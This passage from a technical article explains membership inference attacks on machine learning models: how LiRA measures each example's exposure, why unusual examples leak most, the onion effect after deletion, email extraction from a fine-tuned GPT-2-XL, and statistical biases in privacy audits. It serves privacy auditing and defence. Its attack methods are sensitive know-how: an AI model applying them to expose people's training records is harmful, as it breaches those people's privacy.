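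One attack from earlier research chooses the loss threshold that best separates each group's actual members from its non-members. In a dataset of 2,500 records, this attack appeared to have an advantage of about 4% on the smallest group, which had 50 records. In another simulation, the error grew as the group shrank.

The reason is easiest to see with one member and one non-member whose losses differ only by luck. Half the time, the member has the lower loss, and the best threshold classifies both correctly. Otherwise, it gets only one right. Its average accuracy is therefore 75%, while a threshold chosen in advance would average 50%. In a group of thousands, this luck mostly averages out. Kulynych and colleagues had made a similar mistake in an earlier version of their paper.

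Kulynych and colleagues still found real differences with two other attacks that passed the test. They trained 200 models of each type on random halves of a census dataset and of a set of Texas hospital records. For neural networks with 32 hidden units, attack success differed significantly between racial groups in both datasets. For ordinary logistic regression, they found no significant difference, but the smallest group in the hospital data had only 133 records, so they could easily have missed one. These comparisons use each group's average, so they don't show how many people in a group are at very high risk.

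Taking each patient's highest AUC can distort comparisons too, since a patient with more X-rays has more chances of a high value. In the CheXpert experiment, the number of records alone accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' risk. Most of this disappeared when Askari and Golnari averaged over a patient's records or picked one at random. A group whose members have more X-rays each could therefore look more exposed even if its individual records were no easier to detect. (An attacker who holds all of a patient's records does get the extra chances, so the effect isn't purely an artefact.)

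### Does encoding a patient's race, sex or age expose them?

Image models often pick up a patient's sex, age and race from an X-ray, which could explain why some patients are easier to detect. Askari and Golnari tested this by measuring how confidently a simple classifier could identify each patient's correct sex, race or age group from the image model's numbers. They then checked whether this score predicted the patient's AUC after accounting for the number of records, the number of medical findings, how unusual the images were and the size of the patient's group.

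On CheXpert, how easily a patient's attributes could be read had almost no correlation with how exposed the patient was. In all 72 comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.035 in either direction, and the confidence intervals ruled out a correlation above 0.1. On the second dataset, 22 of 28 comparisons met the same standard. The other six all concerned age, and in each of them the patients whose age was easier to read were less exposed.

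Askari and Golnari also removed the demographic information that a linear classifier can read. For RAD-DINO with a neural network, this barely changed the attack's overall AUC, which went from 0.907 to 0.913. It did reduce a different problem, which was that the models misclassified sick patients as healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group. With BiomedCLIP, this gap fell from 17 percentage points to 5. However, a small neural network could still read a patient's sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's numbers, so the removal was incomplete and the correlations are stronger evidence than this test.

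These results don't contradict the *Nature* audit. Askari and Golnari controlled for group size, which they note partly explains why some groups are over-represented among the most exposed patients in that audit. A patient from a small group can be at higher risk even if the risk doesn't depend on how clearly the model encodes their group. The experiment also covers only small classifiers on top of fixed image models, so the result may not hold when developers train the whole model on patients' images.

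### What a low estimate means for one person

Aerni and colleagues argue that people whose own data leaks have no reason to care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the rest. Conversely, a person whose TPR in an audit is close to the FPR doesn't become easier to detect when someone else's TPR is 99.9%.

When few examples are exposed, a low estimate is also less likely to be wrong than a high one. In the earlier case, where 100 of 50,000 photographs were exposed, more than half of the photographs on the first list were there by chance. Only 12 of the 49,817 photographs left off that list, or about one in 4,000, were truly exposed.

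But a low estimate applies only to the attack, model type and training procedure that the auditor tested. In the CheXpert experiment with RAD-DINO, at most 1.4% of patients had an AUC of 0.9 or more under the linear classifier, compared with 59.6% under the neural network. So at least 58% of patients were below 0.9 under the linear classifier but reached it under the neural network.

Small risks add up when developers train many models on the same record, as they do with public medical datasets. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% for one patient. If 20 models train on the patient's record and the attack's verdicts are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting the patient in at least one of them. If none of the 20 models trains on the record, the chance of at least one false alarm is only 2%.

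## Why are some examples more exposed, and can the ranking change?

An example's exposure depends on how much the model's output for it changes when the model is trained on it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with four CIFAR-10 photographs from their experiment with 1,024 models.

### Hard to predict, easy to fit

A typical photograph has a low loss even under its OUT models, because the other training images are enough to classify it. An unusual one has a high loss under its OUT models. How closely a model fits the photograph after training on it is a separate matter, and Carlini and colleagues show an easy and a harder case of each kind. The numbers below are invented to match this pattern, with a standard deviation of 1 for all log-odds scores:

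| Photograph | Confidence, OUT models | Confidence, IN models | Gap in log-odds | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, easy to fit | 99% | 99.5% | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| Typical, harder to fit | 90% | 94% | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Unusual, easy to fit | 5% | 95% | 5.9 | 99.7% |
| Unusual, harder to fit | 5% | 30% | 2.1 | 16% |

Unusual photographs that models can easily fit are by far the most exposed. Their OUT scores are low, and training on them raises their scores substantially. If models fit an unusual photograph poorly, its IN scores stay closer to its OUT scores, so the attack has more difficulty telling whether the photograph was used for training.

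An example's exposure depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread of its scores. If the most exposed photograph's scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its TPR would fall from 99.7% to 44%, even with the same gap.

### Adding unusual examples on purpose

Carlini and colleagues also tested directly whether unusual examples are more exposed. They added 1,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained shadow models on the enlarged dataset, and measured the distance d between each new image's IN and OUT scores. They compared several sources:

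| Images | Labels | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Original | Close to 0 |
| Images of the same ten classes from another collection | Correct | Somewhat higher |
| Images of other classes, from CIFAR-100 | Random | Higher still |
| CIFAR-10 test images | Random | Highest |

A familiar kind of image with a wrong label is more exposed than an unfamiliar one because training on it raises the label's probability from a lower starting point. Suppose the assigned label is "truck". An OUT model might give that label a 10% probability for a picture of a mushroom, which fits none of the ten classes, but only 0.01% for a clear picture of a frog. If training on these pictures raises both probabilities to 95%, the log-odds increase by 5.1 for the mushroom and 12.2 for the frog.

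Natural examples follow a similar pattern. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that examples far from the centre of their class are particularly vulnerable, even in models that are not overfitted.

### Why a model may need to memorize rare examples

A developer could reduce this exposure by stopping the model from fitting unusual examples so closely, but that might make the model less accurate. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable under certain conditions.

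In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, includes different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains exactly one example of some subpopulations. If nothing else in the data reveals the label of such an example, a trained model can only get it right by memorizing it.

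Memorizing the label helps if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, because similar examples will then turn up often enough in future. It gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. One example from each subpopulation is not enough to determine which case applies, so the learner has to memorize the labels in both cases to get the benefit in the first.

Feldman makes this precise with a lower bound on the expected error:

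error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong).

The cost per example is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appears exactly once in the dataset.

With 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i), τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that only guesses the labels of those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

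Examples with memorized labels are easy to attack. An attacker can answer "member" whenever the model labels an example correctly. The TPR is then the chance that the model labels the example correctly when trained on it, and the FPR is the chance that it does so when trained without it. TPR minus FPR is exactly the memorization score. So if a model has to memorize an example's label to be accurate, that example has to be exposed to some degree.

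The argument has several assumptions:

- The learner does not know in advance which subpopulations are common.
- It cannot predict a subpopulation's label well without seeing an example from it.
- Learning one example's label also helps with others from the same subpopulation.
- Subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n make up a substantial share of the data. Without them, τ is negligible.

Feldman extends the result to mislabelled examples. Memorizing a wrong label can be necessary when the example is the only one of its kind, because the observed label is still the best available prediction. It is unnecessary when the dataset has many similar examples with correct labels.

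Feldman and Zhang's later experiments support the theory, since removing memorized examples made their models significantly less accurate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features can also help a model handle combinations of them. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. The theory also doesn't imply that every exposed example is useful.

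### The onion effect

If most of the risk falls on a few unusual examples, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and used LiRA to measure how often an attacker would correctly guess whether each image was in the training data. With a very fast training procedure, this took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

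They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, a tenth of the dataset. Most were atypical or mislabelled. Finally, they trained new models from scratch on random halves of the remaining 45,000 images and ran the attack again. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate.

In the original CIFAR-10 models, the attack had a TPR of 1.5% at an FPR of 0.01%. Its TPR was only 0.1% on the 45,000 images that were later kept, so the 5,000 that were deleted accounted for more than 90% of the detections. If each image's risk were fixed, the TPR after deletion would have been 0.1%. In the new models it was 0.6%, which was lower than the original overall TPR but six times the earlier rate for the same 45,000 images. On CIFAR-100, the improvement from deletion was also much smaller than the fivefold improvement the researchers expected.

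Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another. They tested and rejected four explanations on CIFAR-10:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors in the risk scores | Compute the scores twice, with 100,000 models each time | The scores had a correlation of 0.9998 |
| A smaller dataset | Delete 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed | The attack's success hardly changed |
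| Deletion frees capacity to memorize other images | Replace the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images | The remaining images stayed exposed |
| Duplicate images | Remove 5,275 duplicates, then repeat the experiment | The effect persisted |

In the test for chance errors, 4,974 images were among the 5,000 most exposed both times. In the 12 repeated audits with 256 models each, the top 10% lists overlapped by only 72% on average. The two studies used different scores and training methods, but much of the instability in the 12 audits would probably disappear if each used enough models.

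Carlini and colleagues also deleted 100 images at a time, recalculating the risk scores after each of 50 rounds. The result was almost the same as deleting 5,000 at once.

### How one example hides another

Carlini and colleagues favor the explanation that unusual examples mask others like them. Suppose A and B are two odd frog photographs. Models trained on A give it an average score of 3. Models trained on neither photograph give A an average of −3, but models trained on B but not A give A an average of 1, because they learn something about A from B. All three groups have a standard deviation of 1.

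About half of A's OUT models have trained on B, and the attacker doesn't know whether the target model is one of them. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the attacker needs a cut-off of about 3.9, which only 19% of A's IN models exceed. Deleting B lowers the required cut-off to 0.1 and raises the TPR to 99.8%, even though A itself is unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues reused their random-half models to find which images mask a given target. For every other image, they took the models trained without it and measured how often the attack was right about the target. The images whose absence gave the highest accuracy are the ones that mask the target most. This method needs no further training, but it needs many models because each comparison uses only some of them.

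They applied this to the ten images whose risk had risen most after the deletion, excluding images with duplicates. The attack's advantage on them had risen from 0.42 to 0.80 on average. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that rise. So the effect is mostly local, which explains why unrelated CIFAR-100 images gave no protection.

Deleting other images has less effect on most images. For ten random images, deleting the 25 most influential other images raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. For ten images that had been almost perfectly safe, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14 on average, and to as much as 0.22 in some cases.

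Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on text containing email addresses, prompted it 25,000 times and noted which addresses it reproduced. After they deleted those addresses and fine-tuned the original model again, the same prompts produced addresses that had not appeared before. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion. Retraining without any deletion revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

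Adding data can expose people too. When Borkar and colleagues added more addresses to the training text, the model usually reproduced more of the addresses already there, in one case over seven times as many. This experiment measured whether a model reproduces training text, a more serious leak than revealing that an example was in the training set.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Curation Leaks* (2026) studies attacks on data curation, the process of choosing what to train on. Deleting the most vulnerable 5% of examples made the attack considerably more successful with one curation method, but with another it had about the same result as deleting random examples (AUCs of 0.940 and 0.944). *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filtering defence on models trained with differential privacy at ε = 10. After filtering, no other image was nearly as exposed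 as the researchers' inserted test image had been.

A risk estimate describes an example within a particular dataset and training procedure. An auditor who finds that a patient's record has a low privacy risk should check it again if other patients withdraw their records, especially similar ones.

### What raises or lowers everyone's risk

Risk also depends on how many examples each class has. Tobaben and colleagues studied image classifiers made by fine-tuning a model that had already trained on other data. For S examples per class, they found that

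log(TPR − FPR) = −β log S − β₀,

with β close to 1/2 at the higher FPRs. With β = 1/2, four times as many examples per class halve the attack's advantage over guessing.

This value comes from a simplified classifier that compares each image with the average of its class's training images. If the class has S training images, one image contributes 1/S of that average, while the random choice of the other images moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The image's effect relative to this random variation therefore shrinks as 1/√S. In this model, an image's risk also tends to increase with its distance from the centre of its class, which fits the results for unusual examples. The effect of class size may help explain why small groups were over-represented among the most exposed patients in the medical audit.

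The most exposed examples benefit less from extra data. On a two-class dataset of tissue images, Tobaben and colleagues found a β between 0.48 and 0.57 for the quantiles of individual risk they examined, but only 0.27 for the most exposed image. With 100 times as many examples per class, the attack's advantage falls by a factor of 10 if β is 0.5, but only by a factor of about 3.5 if β is 0.27.

They extrapolated these trends to estimate how much data would bring the TPR at 10% FPR down to the limit that differential privacy with ε = 1 guarantees. The average TPR would reach that limit at 160 examples per class, and the most exposed example's TPR would reach it at 7 million. The second figure is very uncertain because each image has only about 128 IN models, so chance error inflates the highest TPR estimate. That error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so it would make the highest TPR seem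 to fall more slowly than it does.

The power law may not hold for models trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues compared their predictions with the published CIFAR and ImageNet results for such models, and the real TPRs were higher. The law also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training set.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Carlini and colleagues, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones of the same type. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) made models harder to attack, and stronger augmentation helped more. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, made little difference.

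Overfitting explains only part of the difference in exposure. Models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy were generally easier to attack, but the attack's true-positive rate differed by a factor of 100 between some models with identical gaps. A developer who checks only for overfitting could easily miss a serious leak.

### Does it help to delete or specially protect the riskiest examples?

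Deletion protects the people whose records are deleted, but it can raise the risk for others. It can also reduce accuracy, as Feldman's theory predicts. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) removed three layers of exposed examples in turn and found that accuracy fell while the remaining examples became more vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can get records deleted could choose the ones whose presence makes a particular person's data harder to detect. Adding copies of an exposed record doesn't protect it, because an attacker can more easily tell two copies from none than one copy from none.

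Another option is to keep the exposed examples but give them less weight in training. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, first measured each CIFAR-10 image's risk with up to 900 shadow models, using the score

t = (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²).

They then multiplied each image's influence on training by a weight of e^(−max(0, αt − β)), where α and β are settings unrelated to the earlier uses of these letters. With α = β = 2, an image with t = 1 keeps its full weight, while one with t = 2 gets a weight of 14%. They also added random noise to every training step, and trained more than 300 new models for each setting:

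| Training | Approximate TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18% | 0.89 | 70.0% |
| Lower weights only | 9% | 0.88 | 68.4% |
| A little noise only | 4% | 0.76 | 69.7% |
| Lower weights and a little noise | 0.6% | 0.67 | 70.5% |
| Three times the noise, no weighting | 0.14% | 0.56 | 65.6% |

Lower weights and a little noise together cut the pooled TPR by a factor of about 30 without a significant change in accuracy. The highest t fell from nearly 7 to slightly above 2, so the most exposed image is much safer than before but still far from safe. For scores that follow bell curves, the AUC is Φ(t), so a t of 2 means an AUC of 0.98. If the IN and OUT spreads are also equal, the attack would still detect that image in about 40% of its IN models at an FPR of 0.1%.

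Risk scores fell for the most exposed images and, with noise, for the rest too, so there was no obvious onion effect. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that this question has not yet been examined in detail. The models were much less accurate than good CIFAR-10 classifiers. Brännvall and colleagues also left out the step of DP-SGD that caps each example's influence, so their method has no formal privacy guarantee.

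Even with a formal guarantee, one person's risk can depend on other people's choices. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* examines a method that lets each person choose their own ε. The method uses the records of people who want strong protection in fewer training steps. To keep the average number of records per step constant, it must use everyone else's more often. Everyone's chosen ε and δ still hold, but a single pair of these values doesn't determine the TPR at every FPR, so an attacker's success can rise. By strategically choosing other participants' privacy settings, the researchers substantially increased the membership inference risk of 62% of the people they targeted. They propose adding a limit on this extra risk to each person's guarantee.

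## What biases come from pooling scores and from drawing every half from one dataset?

With a few hundred models, an auditor has too few OUT scores for any one example to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Many audits therefore pool the scores of thousands of examples. They also draw every training set from a single dataset, usually because the auditor has no other data. Jälkö and colleagues find that pooling mixes examples with very different FPRs, and that drawing from one dataset makes examples look easier to detect than they would be if every model had a fresh dataset.

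### What a pooled rate averages

Suppose an audit covers n examples with K OUT models each, and applies one threshold to all the scores. Example i then causes K × FPRᵢ false alarms, so

pooled FPR = (K × FPR₁ + ... + K × FPRₙ) / (K × n) = the average of FPR₁, ..., FPRₙ.

The same argument applied to IN models shows that the pooled TPR is the average of the per-example TPRs. If one example has an FPR of 2% and another 0%, pooling the two gives an FPR of 1%, which is wrong for both.

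LiRA easily produces such a mixture. Take the two earlier photographs whose IN and OUT averages are 3 and 0.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold of 1.67 on log Λ gives a pooled FPR of 1%:

| Photograph | FPR at the shared threshold | TPR at the shared threshold | TPR if its own FPR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3 | 2.0% | 83% | 75% |
| Gap of 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Average | 1.0% | 41% | 39% |

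For the second photograph, log Λ rarely reaches 1.67, whether or not the model trained on it, because the photograph's two curves are so close together. Nearly all the false alarms therefore come from the first photograph.

The pooled TPR of 41% is slightly higher than the two photographs' average of 39% when each has an FPR of 1%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why the pooled TPR is higher. For a fixed overall FPR, a shared threshold on the likelihood ratio allows false alarms where they add the most detections, which is on the exposed examples. Jälkö and colleagues consistently found higher TPRs with plain pooling, which they call an overestimate of the average risk.

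Whether pooling overestimates the risk depends on the attacker. Someone who targets thousands of people and cares only about the total number of false accusations would use a shared threshold. But a patient can't learn from either average how often such an attacker would detect them at a 1% false positive rate.

Jälkö and colleagues warn that uneven FPRs can distort comparisons between defences, and that they make pooled rates unreliable for auditing differential privacy. Pooling can't produce a false violation, though. As with averaging over datasets, a minimum ε calculated from pooled rates is still valid, apart from sampling error, but may be too low. With a negligible δ, the pooled rates in the table give a minimum ε of 3.7, while the first photograph alone, at an FPR of 1%, gives a minimum of 4.3.

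### A common scale for all examples

Jälkö and colleagues correct the uneven FPRs by rescaling the scores before pooling them:

1. For each example, estimate the mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out of its OUT scores.
2. Replace every score s of that example with z = (s − μ_out) / σ_out, and reverse the sign if training on the example lowers its score.
3. Pool the z values of all the examples and apply a single cut-off.

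Every example's OUT scores now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a cut-off on z works like offline LiRA. If the OUT scores are normally distributed, a cut-off of 3.09 gives each example an FPR of 0.1%. The rescaling is reversible, so it doesn't make any single example easier or harder to detect. When the IN and OUT spreads differ, the full likelihood ratio would detect more members, so the average TPR from the rescaled scores is a lower limit.

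Pooling still helps because it gives an auditor many scores. With 256 models and 10,000 records, there are 1.28 million OUT scores, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 1,280 false alarms.

To test the correction, Jälkö and colleagues used 10,000 records from Adult, a US census dataset, and 1,000 from a dataset of credit applications. Their classifier was TabPFN, which takes the training records as part of its input instead of adjusting its weights to them. Preparing one model takes less than two minutes, so they could prepare 4,096 for each dataset. This gave them enough OUT models per record to measure each record's own FPR, at least roughly.

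With plain pooling, a noticeable share of the records had FPRs well above the target. Rescaling brought the records' FPRs closer to targets of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. As the number of models grew, the average of the separately measured TPRs also approached the TPR from the rescaled scores, while the TPR from plain pooling stayed too high.

Taking the cut-off from a bell curve instead of counting inflated the TPRs, especially with 512 models or fewer. A cut-off from Student's t-distribution, which allows for heavier tails, could give accurate results with 256 models or more.

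The corrected figure is a TPR at a known FPR, but it is still an average, so safe examples lower it. Jälkö and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation should ideally focus on the most vulnerable examples.

### Why halves of one dataset are too alike

Two random halves of the same 50,000 photographs share about 12,500, whereas two sets of 25,000 drawn separately from a population of many millions would share almost none. Models trained on random halves are therefore more alike than models trained on fresh datasets, and their scores for the frog vary less.

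The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose each training example pushes the frog's score up or down by some amount with variance v, and the score is the average of these amounts. Across fresh datasets of N examples, the score has a variance of v/N. Part of this variation comes from the pool. If an auditor could draw many pools of N₊ examples each, the pools' averages would have a variance of v/N₊. But the auditor has only one pool, and its average affects every model equally, so this part of the variation never appears in the scores. The variance that the auditor sees is

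v/N − v/N₊ = (v/N) × (1 − N/N₊).

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 − N/N₊ the finite population correction. For random halves it is 1/2, so the standard deviation shrinks by 29%. The gap between the IN and OUT averages doesn't shrink with it, so the frog looks more exposed.

The following table shows how large the error can be for an example with a gap of one standard deviation across fresh datasets. It assumes equal IN and OUT spreads, and that all the variation comes from the choice of training data:

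| Share of the pool in each training set | Measured AUC | Measured TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% (fresh datasets) | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 4.7% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 53% |

When each model trains on half of the dataset, a true AUC of 0.76 appears as 0.84, and the TPR is more than twice its true value. Training more models doesn't reduce this bias, because their training data would all come from the same pool.

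Jälkö and colleagues first checked the formula in a simulation where they could calculate the true standard deviations. Each "model" was the average of 500 records out of 1,000, and a record's score measured how closely the record lined up with that average. Across 2,048 models, the measured standard deviations clustered around 0.71 times the true ones, as the formula predicts. Dividing by this factor brought them close to the true values, with some scatter.

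### Two ways to correct the spread

The simple correction divides each measured variance by 1 − N/N₊, which doubles it for random halves. A patient with a measured AUC of 0.90 would have a corrected AUC of 0.82, and one with 0.99 would have 0.95. The order of the patients doesn't change, because the correction divides every patient's AUC distance (the number inside Φ) by the same factor.

However, some of the variation doesn't depend on which examples a model trained on. Random initial weights, for instance, add as much variation to models trained on halves as to models trained on fresh datasets. The simple correction doubles this part too, which makes the example look safer than it is.

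The decomposed correction separates the two parts. It treats the measured variance as

measured variance = (1 − N/N₊) × A + B,

where A is the variance that fresh datasets would cause and B is everything that doesn't depend on the size of the pool. One measurement can't reveal both A and B, so the auditor needs a second group of models, with training sets of the same size drawn from a pool of a different size.

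Suppose an example's scores have a variance of 1.00 when each training set is half of its pool and 0.68 when it is 90%. The factors are 0.5 and 0.1, so A = (1.00 − 0.68) / 0.4 = 0.8 and B = 0.6. Fresh datasets would give a variance of 1.4. If the gap is 2 and the IN and OUT variances are equal, the estimates are:

| Method | Variance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Simple correction | 2.0 | 0.84 |
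| Decomposed correction | 1.4 | 0.88 |

The auditor doesn't need any new data for this. With 50,000 photographs, the first group of models can train on random halves, and the second can train on 25,000 photographs drawn from a fixed set of about 27,800. But the second group covers only the photographs in the smaller set, and subtracting one noisy variance from another gives a very noisy result. With 256 models in each group, the estimate of A for the example's IN scores would be 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.35, which would fall to about 0.12 with 2,048 models in each.

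Jälkö and colleagues used 2,048 models for each pool size. Each model had 1,000 training records, which made up between 10% and 90% of the pool, depending on its size. One experiment trained the final layer of an image classifier on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images. Measured AUCs rose as each model's share of the pool grew, and the simple correction largely restored them to their values for fresh datasets. The other experiment used TabPFN on the census records. The AUCs rose again, but the simple correction pushed the average AUC below its true value, and the decomposed correction came closer.

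An auditor with one group of models can use the simple correction as a reasonable lower figure and the uncorrected AUC as an upper one. If the spreads are equal, the value for fresh datasets should lie between them, apart from estimation error.

### Which dataset is the risk about?

These corrections assume that the auditor wants to know about fresh datasets. There are at least three different questions an auditor might ask about the frog:

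- **Fresh datasets:** If a developer collected new photographs from the same population and might have included the frog, how easily could an attacker tell?
- **Halves of this dataset:** If a developer trained on a random half of these 50,000 photographs, how easily could an attacker tell whether the frog was in it?
- **This exact dataset:** If a developer trained on these photographs and no others, with or without the frog, how easily could an attacker tell which?

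In the last case, only the randomness of training is left. The formula covers all three cases, since the factor 1 − N/N₊ is 1 for fresh datasets, 1/2 for halves and 0 for the exact dataset. For the example in the previous table, the variances are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, which give AUCs of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.97 if the gap stays the same.

Drawing every half from one dataset biases the estimate upwards only if the auditor wants the risk for models trained on fresh datasets. For models trained on random halves of this dataset, the measured spread of scores is already correct. For models trained on one exact dataset, the measured scores vary too much, and correcting for fresh datasets increases the error.

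The gap can change between datasets, because a record can stand out in one but not in another. This is the main argument for estimating risk for the exact dataset. *Lost in the Averages* and its 2025 workshop version, by Krčo and colleagues, point out that a developer releases a model trained on one dataset, so the people in it have little use for an average over datasets that nobody trained on.

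Krčo and colleagues tested how much this matters for programs that generate artificial census records. For a given record in a dataset of 1,000, they trained 500 generators with the record and 500 with a random replacement, changing only the random seed otherwise. They then repeated the audit with a new dataset for every generator, drawn from a much larger pool. In both audits they used the same attack, which knew nothing about the other records in the target's dataset. They called a record high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8 in its own dataset, and counted how many of these records the second audit missed. The first version, *Lost in the Averages*, also included two classifiers, which the researchers attacked with LiRA:

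| Model | Data | High-risk records missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop generator | Adult | 94% |
| Synthpop generator | UK census | 94% |
| Baynet generator | Adult | 73% |
| Baynet generator | UK census | 75% |
| Image classifier | CIFAR-10 | 40% |
| Income classifier | Adult | 100% |

The researchers also measured the AUC for one census record in 15 datasets. It ranged from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.8. The audit with fresh datasets gave an AUC of 0.62 for the same record.

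Pooling across datasets causes the same problem as pooling across examples. Krčo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed attack, the error rates in an audit with fresh datasets converge to the average of the rates within each dataset. Those rates can differ widely. For photograph A from the onion effect, which had the lookalike B, the cut-off of 3.9 gave an overall FPR of 0.1%, the average of 0.2% when B was in the training set and practically zero when it wasn't.

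The miss rates sound worse than the typical error. Averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle, so few records stay above a high threshold. The miss rate also ignores records that look risky on average but are safe in their own dataset. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a record's two AUCs was between 0.04 and 0.11. For Synthpop on Adult, the difference was more than 0.1 for 15% of records and reached 0.26 for one. On a sample of 20 records, the difference shrank as the datasets grew from 200 to 10,000 records but didn't disappear.

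These comparisons also apply less to random halves than to fresh datasets. Each census dataset of 1,000 records came from a pool of more than 15,000, so any two had few records in common. With random halves, each of a record's neighbours is present half the time, so the estimate should stay closer to the record's risk in the full dataset.

Differential privacy gives a second reason to measure risk for the exact dataset, because it directly limits error rates with all the other records fixed. The attacker it guards against may also know those records, which can make a large difference. On 500 census records, the ordinary attack on Synthpop had an average AUC of 0.60 whether the dataset was fixed or changed each time. An attacker who knew the rest of the data reached 0.79 with a fixed dataset, but only 0.64 with a changing one.

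Most attackers don't have that knowledge, though, which is the best argument for using fresh datasets. An AUC within a fixed dataset assumes a cut-off that suits that dataset. An attacker who doesn't know whether photograph B was in the training set can't choose the right cut-off for photograph A. Using fresh datasets includes this uncertainty. They are also the natural choice for a hospital that retrains its model on new patients every year, or for a regulator who has to judge a training procedure before anyone has collected the data. Carlini and colleagues define LiRA's IN and OUT distributions over fresh datasets, even though they draw their shadow models from one. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a survey of the games used to define such attacks formally, describes resistance in one of them as protecting every record, including outliers, in an average dataset.

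In a fixed-dataset audit, every record can share the same IN models, because they all train on the full dataset. Each record still needs its own OUT models, so sharing saves only about half of the 12.8 million trainings calculated earlier for 50,000 examples.

The question about halves has a practical advantage because it is the only one that can be answered from the shared design without correction. It also fits an attacker who has a list of candidates, such as the patients of one clinic, and wants to know which were selected for a study. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues, however, that selection from a known pool may reveal nothing. If everyone in the pool has lung cancer, an attacker who finds out that a patient was randomly selected for training learns nothing new about that patient's health.

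The objection is right about harm, but a random-half audit still shows how clearly a record's presence affects the model. That matters if the developer later uses the same procedure on a training set where membership is sensitive, as in the HIV example.

### From half-size models to the released model

Developers usually release a model trained on all their data, not on a random half, so the auditor has no OUT models for any example. The attack also makes only one membership guess per example on the released model, which isn't enough to estimate that example's TPR.

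Training on the full dataset instead of a random half changes an example's privacy risk in two opposing ways. Each example usually has less influence on a model trained on more data, which narrows the gap between its scores with and without it in the training set. But when the other examples are fixed, the scores also vary less between models, which makes a given gap easier to detect. This smaller spread may partly explain why Aerni and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 13.4% on ordinary photographs when 49,500 of the other examples were in every training set, compared with about 4% for random halves. An auditor therefore can't assume that half-size models overestimate the risk of training on the full dataset.

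Lookalikes also affect these estimates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate on photograph A was 19% across random halves of the dataset, but 99.8% after A's lookalike, photograph B, was deleted. If the full dataset contains B and the attacker knows this, the true positive rate is 14%.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on public, full-size CIFAR-10 models that somebody else had trained, using about 213 IN models and 43 OUT models per image. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack had a TPR of about 5% on a ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier. The TPR fell to about 4% when the shadow models were of a smaller or larger type from the same family.

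This shows that the attack doesn't depend on half-size targets or on the researchers' own training runs. It doesn't show that the per-example estimates are right for a full-size model, because the TPR is pooled over the 50,000 members of one target model. The FPR is also fairly uncertain, since 0.1% of the 10,000 non-members is only ten images.

In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues asked whether the attack benefits from shadow models that share training images with the target. They call this overlap a strong assumption, which they made mainly because some of their datasets were small. For this test they used CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10. They trained the target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each, and compared three arrangements:

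| Source of the shadow models' training images | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole collection, including the target's images | Baseline |
| Only images that the target did not train on | No change in the attack's success |
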